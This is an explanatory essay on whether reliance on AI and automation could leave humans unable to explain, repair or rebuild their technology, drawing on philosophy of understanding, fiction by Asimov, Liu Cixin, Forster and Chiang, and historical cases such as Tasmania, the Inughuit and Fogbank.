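# Could humans lose the ability to understand the systems they rely on? AI and the long-run future of technical knowledge

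## What would it mean to stop understanding the systems we rely on?

People in industrial societies depend every day on machines and methods they could not explain, let alone build. This rarely matters, because other people can. But people have long worried that a civilisation might go on using its science and technology for generations after the last person able to explain, repair or rebuild them had died. Isaac Asimov's Foundation stories and Liu Cixin's "Taking Care of God" are the best-known depictions of this. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the worry practical, because AI systems now do much of the work, including scientific research, through which human experts used to acquire and maintain their skills. There are also serious arguments that the loss is unlikely, harmless or reversible. Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to understand a technology and who needs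 to understand it.

Understanding a system can mean being able to use it, repair it or explain it. Anyone who can drop in the bread and press the lever can use an electric toaster. To repair it, a person has to trace the fault to, say, a broken heating wire and fit a new one. To explain it, they have to say why the wire gets hot (it resists the current passing through it) and what would happen if the wire were different. A longer wire, for example, would have more resistance, so it would draw less current from the same socket and brown the bread more slowly.

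Building a toaster from raw materials is harder still. Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, tried it after buying a toaster for £3.94 and taking it apart. The V&A's catalogue record, *The Toaster Project*, describes his journeys to the Forest of Dean for iron, to the west coast of Scotland for mica and to Anglesey for water with copper dissolved in it. After nine months and £1,187.54, he had a toaster described in Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* as a "half-baked, handmade pastiche" of the shop model. According to Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*, he had meant to use only tools that require no specialised knowledge, roughly those available before the industrial revolution. He ended up smelting iron ore in a microwave oven and making a furnace out of hairdryers and a chimney pot, so he still relied on factory-made equipment.

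Using, repairing, explaining and rebuilding a device are separate abilities, and a person can usually have one without another. A repairer can replace a faulty part without knowing any theory of electricity, and a physics teacher may know the theory but have no idea how to open the case. Thwaites plainly understood toasters much better than he could make them. One person's inability to rebuild a device is therefore weak evidence that people no longer understand it.

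### Understanding, knowledge and skill

Here, understanding a system means being able to explain why it works, predict how changes would affect it, and work out what is wrong when it fails and how to fix it. People can use a device without understanding it, but rebuilding one requires both understanding and resources such as ore, tools and suppliers.

Knowing why something happens can require much less than understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the case of someone who knows why the tides rise and fall because a reliable source told her that the moon's gravity causes them. But the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that she would go on asking questions until she saw how the moon's pull produces the rise, and until then she could hardly work out why most coasts have two high tides a day. By contrast, a mechanic who understands car engines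 can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) take this contrast to its limit by imagining an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People who relied on it would have a vaccine for each new virus, but none of them could explain how the vaccine worked or carry on if the oracle stopped answering.

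Philosophers disagree about how far one person can pass understanding to another by telling them things. Myles Burnyeat held that telling does not pass on understanding in the way that it passes on knowledge. A teacher can describe diabetes perfectly well to a class that fails to grasp it. Others reply that telling is enough when people share the right background. If a friend arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands at once, because he already knows about roads and appointments. On either view, an explanation left in an archive will help future readers who already have the background and may be useless to those who do not. Feeling that one understands something is not a reliable guide either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that many people believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift but are badly mistaken.

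Some of what experts know is never recorded because they cannot fully put it into words. People learn this tacit knowledge by practicing beside those who have it. The classic statement of the idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His example is a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may even hold an entirely wrong theory of it. He thought much scientific and medical skill was also tacit. A textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to become expert at classifying new insects. *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, in Veritas Journal, quotes a passage in which he says an apprentice picks up rules by watching, "including those which are not explicitly known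 to the master himself."

Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the separate acts that make up a skill, and that such findings may help in training, but he held that the learner still has to discover the knack of combining those acts. He also equated tacit knowing with understanding itself, which goes further than the definitions used here. It is more useful to keep the two apart, because a society could lose either one. The cyclist can ride without being able to explain how, and an engineer who has never ridden may be able to explain it.

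### Who has to understand

In 1958 the economist Leonard Read argued that no single person knows how to make a pencil. As Futility Closet's *The Toaster Project* (2025) recounts, the cedar, graphite, lacquer, glue and other materials come from specialists who never meet, and the president of the pencil company contributes only a little of the know-how. Humanity still knows how to make pencils because it has collective understanding, which is spread across a community, and no one member needs to have all of it.

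We would lose understanding of a system only if some part of it could no longer be explained or repaired by any living person or group of people working together. Individuals have long not understood how the whole system works, so that alone would not count. Heidari and Mohseni similarly argue that relying on a human expert is acceptable because the understanding still exists in somebody whom others can question and hold to account. They also adopt a warning from the philosophical literature that it is meaningless to say a group understands something if none of its members has to grasp any of it, so each part of the system needs a person who understands it.

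A community can lose those people in two ways. Deskilling is the weakening of a skill in people who once had it, through lack of use. Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because a machine does the work they would have learned from. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, applies both words to doctors who work with diagnostic software. A physician of thirty years' standing who lets the software do the reasoning may grow rusty. A junior who has had it since her first day on the ward may never form the skill, and Greengrass adds the possibility of "mis-skilling", in which she absorbs the software's errors as if they were medicine. ("Deskilling" has an older life in the study of work, where writers often connect it with Harry Braverman's critique of capitalism. *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies*, on Swedish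 care for older adults, uses it for the displacement of skills as well as their erosion.)

Over generations, never learning a skill is probably worse than losing it through disuse. Experts who are out of practice can practise again and can still teach. But if a whole cohort never learns, no one will be left to teach the skill once the older experts retire.

### The argument

With these terms the argument can stand as six premises.

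1. Automation removes the need to practise. When a machine does a task reliably and cheaply, people have little reason to go on doing it themselves.
2. Skill that people do not practise fades, and they do not pass it on.
3. Records alone cannot replace it, because part of the skill is tacit and because even plain explanations need prepared readers.
4. The loss goes unnoticed while the machines work.
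5. Past some point the loss is hard to reverse.
6. This would be bad.

If all six premises are true, growing reliance on automation could leave humanity dependent on technology that no human can explain, repair or rebuild, and people alive today have a reason to prevent that. The first three premises are about how understanding disappears, the next two are about why nobody would fix the problem in time, and the last is a value judgement. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to them, and a reader may well accept some and reject others.

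Whether automation removes the need to practise depends on the job, and the evidence comes from records of what people do after the machine arrives. A tool that takes over one step may leave the others to people or create new work in coordination and troubleshooting. Heidari and Mohseni think AI differs from earlier tools in this respect because it can carry out the whole cycle of research, including the checking and criticism that people would otherwise use to catch its mistakes.

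Skills can fade within individuals or die out between generations. Experiments can test for the first by letting people work with an aid and then taking it away. Evidence for the second has to come from the history of crafts and industries, or from figures on how many people are still in training. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes how such a loss could happen in science. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a laboratory may sensibly hire fewer students and buy more computing. Output rises at first, but then the supply of trained scientists shrinks, and eventually so does the capacity to evaluate and correct the AI systems. This is a forecast based on incentives and should be weighed against other forecasts. A skill also dies out only if nobody keeps it up, and a single workshop, a rival country or a club of enthusiasts might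 be enough to preserve it.

The natural way to test the claim about records is to look at attempts to revive a technique from documents after its practitioners had gone. Polanyi's examples make it plausible that such attempts will be difficult, but not that success is impossible. Every technique's first inventor worked without instructions, and people with good records and time for trial and error ought to do better. Much of the dispute is over how long recovery would take and what a society would live on in the meantime.

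Perhaps the least obvious premise is that people can lose understanding unnoticed while the machines still work, and Greengrass gives a good reason for it. Two doctors may reach the same correct decision with the software's help, although one did most of the reasoning and the other did almost none. A hospital that counts correct decisions will see no difference between them. The difference appears when the software is unavailable or wrong, so the relevant evidence comes from breakdowns and from deliberate tests without the software. Whether the loss goes unnoticed is therefore partly a matter of choice, because an institution that ran such tests regularly would detect it. The institution might still not act if practice is expensive and each institution hopes another will pay for it.

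Irreversibility is the hardest to study directly. Historical recoveries give some idea of what has been possible, and economic models can show which assumptions would make a decline reinforce itself. Jeannot fears an intellectual dependency with "no obvious exit", in which people need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them. The dependency is also material, as Thwaites's microwave illustrates. People build modern machines with other modern machines, so a society that had lost several links in this chain at once would find each harder to restore. The phrase "past some point" is vague. That point might be the death of the last person able to teach a skill, but a motivated learner with a good archive might recover the skill even then.

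No experiment can settle whether it would be bad to stop understanding the systems we rely on. The answer depends partly on how likely those systems are to fail and partly on whether human understanding is worth having even when they work.

The full argument requires all six premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be about 26 per cent. But they are not independent. For example, a society that fails to notice a loss will let it run further, which makes it harder to reverse. The figure is therefore only a caution against treating a series of plausible steps as a near-certainty. A partial loss, in a few techniques or a few countries, would require much less than the full argument.

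One objection to the whole argument is that people have always lost skills, and civilisation has managed without them. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* acknowledges that people have always lost skills, even while it warns of deskilling among scientists. Few physicists, for example, can derive the results on which their own instruments depend. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when individuals gave up a task in the past, the understanding it needed usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers, whereas AI can take over a task without any human retaining that understanding. Their answer is strong where this happens, but weaker where specialists still practise or where people can learn from the AI system what they would once have learned from a colleague.

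### Two routes to the same end

The six premises describe people losing what they or their predecessors once knew. A society could end up in much the same position without forgetting anything if machines kept producing theories, drugs and designs that no person had ever understood. Jeannot treats this as a separate problem and compares it to chess. The best programs beat every human player, and even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why a program chooses a move. They trust the move because the program wins. Science done this way would predict the results of experiments very accurately, but nobody could argue with its theories, extend them, or tell where they would fail.

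This second route differs from never-skilling, in which newcomers fail to pick up a skill that somebody once had, because here there was never anyone to learn from. It also predates AI. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and Heidari and Mohseni point out that the same is still true of lithium. AI could increase the proportion of results that nobody understands by producing them faster than people can explain them.

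On this route, the argument depends on the claim that human explanation will not keep up with machine-made results, rather than on the premises about practice and fading. The evidence for that claim comes from how often, and how soon, people work out why such results hold. The prospects of repair also differ. Humans once mastered any technique that has since been forgotten, so we know they can. There is no such guarantee for a theory that a machine has built from its own concepts, which may have a short explanation that nobody has found yet, or none that a person could understand. The two routes can also reinforce each other. A field that trains fewer people will have fewer who could work out what the machines produce, and young scientists have less reason to enter a field whose newest results nobody can teach.

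## How do Asimov and Liu Cixin picture the loss?

Novelists have imagined both routes. Isaac Asimov's version, the most famous, has little to do with thinking machines, while Liu Cixin's depends on them. In a second story by Asimov, and in stories by E. M. Forster and Ted Chiang, the loss has other causes, which change the chances of recovery.

### An empire that reveres its past

Asimov's *Foundation* (1951) describes a Galactic Empire that has lasted twelve thousand years and is about to fall. Hari Seldon, who invented a mathematical science of mass behaviour called psychohistory, predicts that thirty thousand years of barbarism will follow. On trial for his predictions, he blames the fall on bureaucracy, fading initiative, "a freezing of caste, a damming of curiosity" and a hundred other things. He says that even a thousand people could not hold all human knowledge, so when society breaks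 up, each survivor will have only a tiny fragment of it. The fragments will be useless on their own, and nobody will pass them on.

Fifty years later the outer provinces have begun to secede. Seldon's followers, the Foundation, have settled on Terminus, a remote planet with almost no metal. An envoy from the new kingdom of Anacreon arrives to demand tribute, and the mayor, Salvor Hardin, innocently asks him whether Anacreon could spare some plutonium for the local power station. The envoy does not know that power stations stopped using plutonium long ago, so Hardin concludes that Anacreon has gone back to oil and coal.

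The centre of the Empire is not much better off. Its chancellor, Lord Dorwin, dabbles in archaeology and wants to know which planet humans came from. He researches this by reading the great archaeologists of the past and weighing them against each other. The book that excites him is about eight hundred years old and relies on a still earlier one. When Hardin asks why he does not go to the planet in question and look, Dorwin finds the idea crude, because he thinks the old masters did the work better than anyone living could. Hardin then asks about a nuclear plant that has melted down. Dorwin replies that it had broken down before, that the repairs were poor, and that men who understand the technical details are hard to find. The government is considering restrictions on nuclear power, but, as Hardin later complains to his colleagues, nobody proposes to train more technicians.

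About a century after that, a Foundation trader named Hober Mallow gets into a power station on Siwenna, an old imperial world, by bribing a tech-man with a personal force shield. The tech-men are a hereditary caste, and the generators they tend have run for generations. Mallow asks the man what he would do if a vital part were destroyed. According to LitCharts' *Part 5, Chapter 12*, the man insists that the generators never fail and angrily ends the conversation. Shmoop's *Foundation Part V, Chapter 12 Summary* adds that the shield stops working two days later and he never finds out how to fix it. The generators are a better example of lost knowledge than the shield, which came from the Foundation. Asimov writes in *Foundation and Empire* (1952) that even the Empire at its height could not have made the Foundation's nuclear gadgets so compact. The generators, however, were the tech-men's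 own responsibility, and had worked so well for so long that the tech-men had no occasion to learn how to repair them.

The Foundation deliberately keeps its neighbours ignorant too. Hardin gives the surrounding kingdoms nuclear power, clinics and factories, but presents it all as religion, at first because their people took science for sorcery anyway. The priests who run the power stations are trained on Terminus, but their knowledge is "purely empirical" and they believe in the ritual. One of them, travelling to a course on radioactive drugs for cancer, knows the drugs only as the Holy Food. The kingdoms send their ablest people for this training every year, and the best of those stay on Terminus as researchers, so the kingdoms keep losing the people most likely to see through the religion. The kingdoms' position is one of epistemic dependence (relying on a device because others are trusted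 to understand it), and it gives the Foundation a weapon. Gunn (2022), in *The Foundation Trilogy by Isaac Asimov*, recounts that after a later enemy, Korell, attacks the Foundation, Korell's imported atomic devices begin to fail and its people rebel to get their prosperity back.

Seldon keeps the Foundation ignorant in much the same way. His predictions hold only for people who do not know them, so he leaves no psychohistory texts on Terminus and sends one trained psychologist, who teaches his pupils only the basics. The Foundation's citizens therefore trust a thousand-year plan that none of them can check. Gunn notes that by the third book they are losing their initiative because they have learned that a hidden group of experts is looking after the plan.

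Political decay, reverence for the past and secrecy cause nearly all the damage in these books, and thinking machines cause none of it. A computer does little more than time the opening of the vault that holds Seldon's recorded messages. People who cite *Foundation* as a warning about AI borrow its picture of ignorant caretakers but substitute a different cause for their ignorance.

The loss is not final either. Seldon tells the court that a giant encyclopedia will spare later generations the work of rediscovery. In a recording played fifty years later, he admits that he never cared whether anyone published a single volume, and that the project was a pretext for getting a charter and a hundred thousand settlers. Those settlers and their descendants overtake the Empire by practising and extending science, so Asimov never has to decide whether the encyclopedia alone would have been enough.

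### Forgetting how to multiply

In Asimov's *The Feeling of Power*, computers have left people unable to do arithmetic. According to Inventaire, the story first appeared in the magazine *If* in February 1958. Earth is at war with the planet Deneb, people carry pocket computers, and other computers design the advanced ones. Then Myron Aub, an ageing low-grade technician, rebuilds some ancient computers as a hobby, studies how they work and learns to imitate them on paper. He multiplies 17 by 23 in front of a general and a congressman, who suspect a trick. The general then picks two four-digit numbers at random. Aub fills several sheets and arrives at 41,537,382, and the general's computer gives the same answer.

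Aub has recovered the skill of calculating by hand, but he cannot explain why his method works. He knows that seven times three is twenty-one because the computer has always given that answer, and when the congressman asks why he writes the next digit where he does, he has no reply. Mathematicians will have to supply the explanation. Even so, the congressman learns to multiply in a week. Aub's patron, the programmer Shuman, is soon doing long division, and Aub is close to square roots.

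This is about as easy as recovery could be. Arithmetic consists of explicit rules and requires very little tacit knowledge, the old machines embodied those rules, and working computers could check every answer. A hobbyist trying to revive a lost way of making steel would have none of these advantages.

Asimov does not treat the recovery of arithmetic as good news. The military takes over the project because a manned missile would be cheaper than a computer-guided one and "a man is much more dispensable". Aub kills himself. The story illustrates skill dying out through disuse, but it also works against the premise that the loss is bad, because people had managed without arithmetic and getting it back promised to make the war worse.

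### The Machine Cradle

Liu published "Taking Care of God" in January 2005, according to Wikipedia's *Taking Care of God*. More than twenty thousand spaceships appear above the Earth, and soon old people in dirty white robes are wandering the cities, asking for food on the grounds that they created the world, which turns out to be true. In the English text in Liu's collection *The Wandering Earth* (2013), one of these gods explains to the United Nations how they became beggars. First they extended their lives to about four thousand years, and people whose thinking had become rigid by the age of two thousand held on to power. Then came the Machine Cradle, an age in which machines maintained and improved themselves and met every need. Over hundreds of generations, the gods forgot their science. Their ships have been running for tens of millions of years and are now wearing out faster than they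 can repair themselves, and the two billion passengers cannot wire up a light bulb.

Liu's story follows most of the argument's first route, except that the gods knew about the loss. Their ships had warned them two thousand years earlier by shipboard time, which left them enough time to go back to school. Instead, they started an old automatic program that seeded the young Earth with life, so that its inhabitants could one day look after them. Liu mentions one dissenter, a woman who set off for the end of the universe hoping to wake the others up. He makes the strong assumption that almost nobody else in a population of two billion had resisted the Cradle.

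In return for being looked after, the gods hand over storage devices that hold everything their civilisation knew about science and technology. Translators put the material into English and every nation gets a copy, but hardly anyone can use any of it. The gods' engines run on antimatter, and the nearest source is 550,000 light years away. Scholars would need perhaps fifty years to grasp just the foundations. The records also omit the intermediate technology that human engineers are looking for, much as today's literature on energy does not explain how to make fire with sticks. The gods cannot teach what they have forgotten, and the ships do not respond. Liu compares humanity to children starting primary school who are given doctoral material and no teacher. Some people decide that it is all a hoax, which nobody can rule out because nobody can follow the papers. One of the gods expects the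 easiest parts to become usable in another century or so.

Liu's archive illustrates the third premise better than anything in *Foundation*, because it is complete and readable but its readers lack the background to understand it. People on another planet that the gods had seeded made a cruder mistake. They took a million gods hostage, extorted a thousand ships, and then demanded that the gods teach them to fly, although the gods had never known how the ships worked.

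Relations on Earth sour as well, and after about a year the gods leave. The god who lodged with a farming family takes the son's old school mathematics, physics and chemistry textbooks. He plans to start with quadratic equations and perhaps, one day, repair the engines. Liu does not say whether he succeeds. If he does, it will be because humans, a younger civilisation, still write books for beginners, which his own archive apparently lacked.

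### Forster's Machine and Chiang's metahumans

Almost a century earlier, *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) had put humanity in a machine's care. Its characters live alone in underground rooms where the Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation, and they come to worship its instruction book. A fashionable lecturer tells them to avoid first-hand ideas and to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of ten interpreters, which is roughly how Lord Dorwin does archaeology.

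By then no one understands the Machine as a whole. Its makers left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a part. That alone need not be a loss, since people who make pencils also each know only part of the process. Forster's society collapses because the Machine also does the repairs. When the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, the committee in charge can only ask for patience. People complain about the mouldy fruit and the stinking bathwater, but after a while they get used to them. Then the Machine stops and those inside die, while some exiles on the surface survive.

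Chiang (2000) imagined the second route in a one-page story for the journal *Nature*, "Catching crumbs from the table". He renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has not received a report of original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, now do the research and share it through a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Human scientists have turned to interpreting this work by deciphering rough translations of metahuman papers, taking metahuman devices apart to find the physics behind them, and observing metahuman laboratories from a distance.

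In Chiang's story, nobody has forgotten anything, and human scientists are as able as ever. They make some progress. For example, experiments have confirmed one reading of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue matching. But the portable detector they use to study a metahuman particle collider is itself a metahuman device, and they cannot explain how the detector works. The editorial's writer still thinks the effort is worthwhile, because it adds to human knowledge and may turn up uses that metahumans would overlook. 4gravitons' physics blog post *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) calls this kind of science "oddly familiar", which suggests that interpreting other people's results is less of a comedown than it sounds.

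### How the stories fit the argument

| Story | Does automation end the need to practise? | Are records enough? | Does the loss go unnoticed? | Do people recover? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundation* | In the power stations; elsewhere politics and deference matter more | Never tested | No, accidents reveal it | Yes, through a colony that kept practising | Forgetting |
| "The Feeling of Power" | Yes | Not needed; old machines suffice | Yes | Yes, through a hobbyist | Forgetting |
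| "Taking Care of God" | Yes | Not for a century or so | No, the ships give warning | Left open | Forgetting for the gods; for humans, results they never understood |
| "The Machine Stops" | Yes | No | Partly; people get used to the faults | Not those inside | Forgetting |
| Chiang's story | No, superior researchers take over | In part, after long study | No, journals discuss it openly | In part, years behind | Results never understood |

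"The Feeling of Power" is the only one of these stories in which nobody notices the loss. In the others, Dorwin knows that technicians are scarce, Liu's gods have two thousand years' notice, and Forster's committees handle a steady flow of complaints, but nobody has both the will and the means to act. The fourth premise may therefore be too narrow. A society could know that it was losing its ability to repair things and still choose restrictions, patience or outside help over the slow work of training people.

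### What fiction can show

A story can show how a set of causes might work together, which helps answer anyone who says that an outcome is inconceivable. Anyone sure that any society would relearn its machines once warned ought to be able to say what Liu's gods would have done differently, and why. But a story gives no evidence of how likely its mechanism is, because the author decides what happens. Asimov wrote one story in which recovery takes a secret plan and a thousand years, and another in which one man recovers the lost knowledge through his hobby. Both are coherent, but neither shows which is the better guide to a real case.

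Authors can also skip the steps that matter most to an argument about likelihood. Editor Eric's *The Machine Stops* points out that Forster never explains how his society came about or why the Machine eventually fails. He didn't need to, because his subject was people who put all their faith in technology. Liu assumes that his ships keep working for tens of millions of years. If real machines broke down every few decades, people would have far more reason to stay in practice.

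Five stories also count for no more than one, because writers borrow from each other and from the same history books. The critic Damon Knight, whose essay Gunn lists, complained that Asimov's trilogy relied too heavily on Edward Gibbon's history of the fall of Rome. Plots also need trouble, and not many people would read a novel in which technicians train their apprentices and the generators keep running. Every detail a writer adds makes the imagined future less probable, even though vivid details make it easier to believe in.

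In *Robot Dreams*, a later collection that reprints "The Feeling of Power", Asimov remarks that a story about future technology can "hit close to home". He gave the characters in that story pocket computers in 1958, and real pocket calculators were on sale by the early 1970s. But schools still teach children to multiply, a skill that people in the story have forgotten.

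## Have societies lost technical knowledge before?

Societies have lost techniques they once used, although archaeologists disagree about how much the most famous case, Tasmania, proves. People walked there from the Australian mainland about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea flooded the land bridge, and the islanders lived in isolation until Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. By that time they used only about 24 kinds of tool, according to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004). Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets, sewn bark canoes and axes with ground edges.

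The Tasmanians may never have had some of these things. The best evidence of loss concerns bone tools. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones in layers 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old, and none soon afterwards. People probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so they may have lost that too. Their stone tools, meanwhile, got slightly better. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, and European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. But one archaeologist thinks the older fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, which would mean that the Tasmanians hadn't been fishing in the first place.

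### Why a small population might lose its skills

Henrich's explanation is that the islanders had too few people to learn from. Suppose everyone who takes up a craft copies its best practitioner. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better, through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. The more learners there are, the more likely one of them is to surpass the teacher.

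Henrich's later paper, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), gives the example of a grandmaster archer who scores 150 on a test and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. Under the model's assumptions, the best novice should score about 180 and become an even better grandmaster. If there are only ten novices, the best should score about 88, and the next class will have a much worse teacher.

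The model puts this into one equation:

average change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners, α is how far the typical learner falls short of the teacher (120 points for the archers), and β measures how widely the learners' results spread (20 points). Euler's constant, 0.577, appears because Henrich models the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the highest values in repeated samples.

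The equation compares a gain with a loss. If skill follows a Gumbel curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N better than the mean, so copying that person offers a gain of that size. But the copies fall short by α − 0.577β on average, which is a little less than α because a few excellent results pull the average up. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the equation. Skill holds steady when the two are equal, that is, when ln N = α/β − 0.577, so the critical population is

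N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The critical population is about 616 learners at a ratio of 7 and about 1,674 at a ratio of 8, and each further unit multiplies it by 2.7. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 1,000 learners, or 800 without the elderly. A thousand learners could go on improving a craft with a ratio of 7, but would gradually lose one with a ratio of 8.

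This would explain why the simpler stone tools improved while more complex equipment vanished, and why the lost skills stayed lost for thousands of years. Individuals might have reinvented them many times, but too few people would have copied each inventor for the skill to last. However, Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any Tasmanian craft and hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them. The critical populations therefore show how the model behaves and are not estimates for bone tools or canoes.

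### Objections to the Tasmanian case

The anthropologist Dwight Read doubted that there was any harmful loss to explain. He argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the islanders' tools were good enough for their needs. Skills take time to learn, and people who change how they get their food may sensibly stop learning some of them. Henrich had already argued against such explanations in his 2004 paper by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder climate and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians hunted with bows, harpoons and seal nets and paddled sewn bark canoes, whereas Tasmanian women sometimes had to swim alongside their crude rafts and pull them. In his 2006 reply to Read, Henrich also scored foraging peoples on the number of parts in their most complex food-getting tools. Tasmania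 should have scored about 27 given its climate, but it scored 7.

These comparisons make it hard to believe that the Tasmanian toolkit was simply the best one for the climate. They are weaker evidence that the Tasmanians lost technical knowledge, because a people's tools may always have been simple.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make. A person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. After abandoning bone points, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. If Henrich's model were right, the harder crafts should have been lost first.

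Their other objections concern the model itself. Studies of small societies suggest that people learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where everyone does so, population size makes no difference to skill. A community can also make up for a shortage of gifted learners by practising more. Of eight studies that weighed population size against at least one rival influence on the complexity of people's tools and culture, six found no link with population size. (The evidence is not all on one side even within this team. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, had found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger of 40 farming and herding groups.)

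Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper already allowed for learning from parents. If only a proportion p of learning comes from the most skilled person and the rest from parents, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same unless p is zero. They cite evidence that foragers learn from outstanding hunters and healers as well as from their parents. They also object that a census of one group leaves out the people its members learn from who may live elsewhere.

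This answers the objection about parents well. The objection about the census is also fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because hardly anyone has measured how many people a prehistoric community learned from. Laboratory results conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups built up more skill, but in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people who could study several earlier paper planes made no progress over the generations, while those who saw only one did. Too many examples may have overwhelmed their memory.

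Henrich and colleagues deferred their answer on Tasmania to a separate paper and remarked that little in the theory depends on this single example. They may well be right, but this does not answer the objection about bone points. Tasmania is therefore poor evidence that isolation made a people forget its most difficult skills, although the mechanism could still operate elsewhere.

### The Inuit who relearned the kayak

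The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland are a better example of loss, because their ancestors certainly had kayaks. According to *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018), they were out of contact with the rest of the world from the seventeenth century, and they no longer had kayaks, bows and arrows or fishing spears when outsiders reached them in the late 1810s.

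The cause is less certain. *The Cultural Niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) attributes the loss to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people who knew how to make these things. But if the kayaks were already gone when the first visitors arrived, that epidemic came too late to explain their loss. An earlier epidemic might have caused it, or the group may have been so small that a few deaths or a few years without practice were enough for the skills to disappear. Explorers counted 140 people in the whole region in the 1850s and about a hundred in the early 1860s.

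The skills came back with a group of migrants. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had left southern Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, after a killing in the 1840s. Jeppesen, Appelt and colleagues (2018), in *Living in an oasis*, recount that he then killed a second person, fled north and joined the Inughuit in the early 1860s. About sixteen newcomers arrived. In 1903, one of them told the explorer Knud Rasmussen, "We taught these people many things." The Inughuit had hunted only from the ice, so each spring they had to catch enough to last the summer. The migrants taught them to hunt from kayaks in open water, and to shoot reindeer and spear salmon, both of which had been plentiful all along. The migrants adopted the local sledge, which was better than their own.

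This account comes from the teachers and may flatter them, but the early visitors' reports support its main point. The Inughuit had no written instructions, and they recovered the skills because another community had kept them up and could demonstrate them.

Some Pacific islanders also lost skill in building canoes. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who reported in 1912 that people in the Torres Islands, in the north of Vanuatu, had only flimsy bamboo craft, although their ancestors must have arrived in something better. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had lost the skill entirely for a time. By the middle of the nineteenth century they were slowly relearning it, but their canoes were still too crude for long voyages. Rivers found no shortage of wood that would explain these losses. His evidence is too thin to establish the cause, but it suggests that islanders can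 lose the ability to make even something as useful as a canoe.

### A nuclear material that nobody could remake

None of these peoples left written instructions for their successors. The United States government had paperwork, money and some of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, but still had difficulty remaking a classified material, code-named Fogbank, from its nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989 for warheads including the W76, which submarines carry. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed a new supply.

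The US nuclear weapons agency lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in some warheads. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with experience of it had retired or left. The agency had recognised the risk early on but managed it badly, which led to a delay of at least a year and $69 million in extra costs.

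Missing records were only part of the problem. An article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, *Fogbank* (2009), describes how engineers rebuilt the process from the surviving records and got a material that did not behave like the old one. They eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which was missing from the purer version that modern suppliers delivered. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so the engineers could not have learned this from the workers themselves or from a complete record of what they knew.

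So part of what disappeared in 1989 was a process that had worked without anyone fully understanding it. The engineers who restored production learned something about Fogbank that its first makers hadn't known. That is an encouraging sign that lost knowledge can be recovered, but these engineers had old samples to compare with their own and a government willing to pay for years of failed attempts.

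The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi warned about this kind of loss well before Fogbank became a problem, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which draws on the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with American weapon designers. The physics of the bomb is widely known, and the laboratories had elaborate computer programs for predicting how a design would behave. But the programs were approximations, and designers had to judge when to trust them. They developed that judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted to build them again would have to reinvent some of the technology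 rather than simply copy the old designs.

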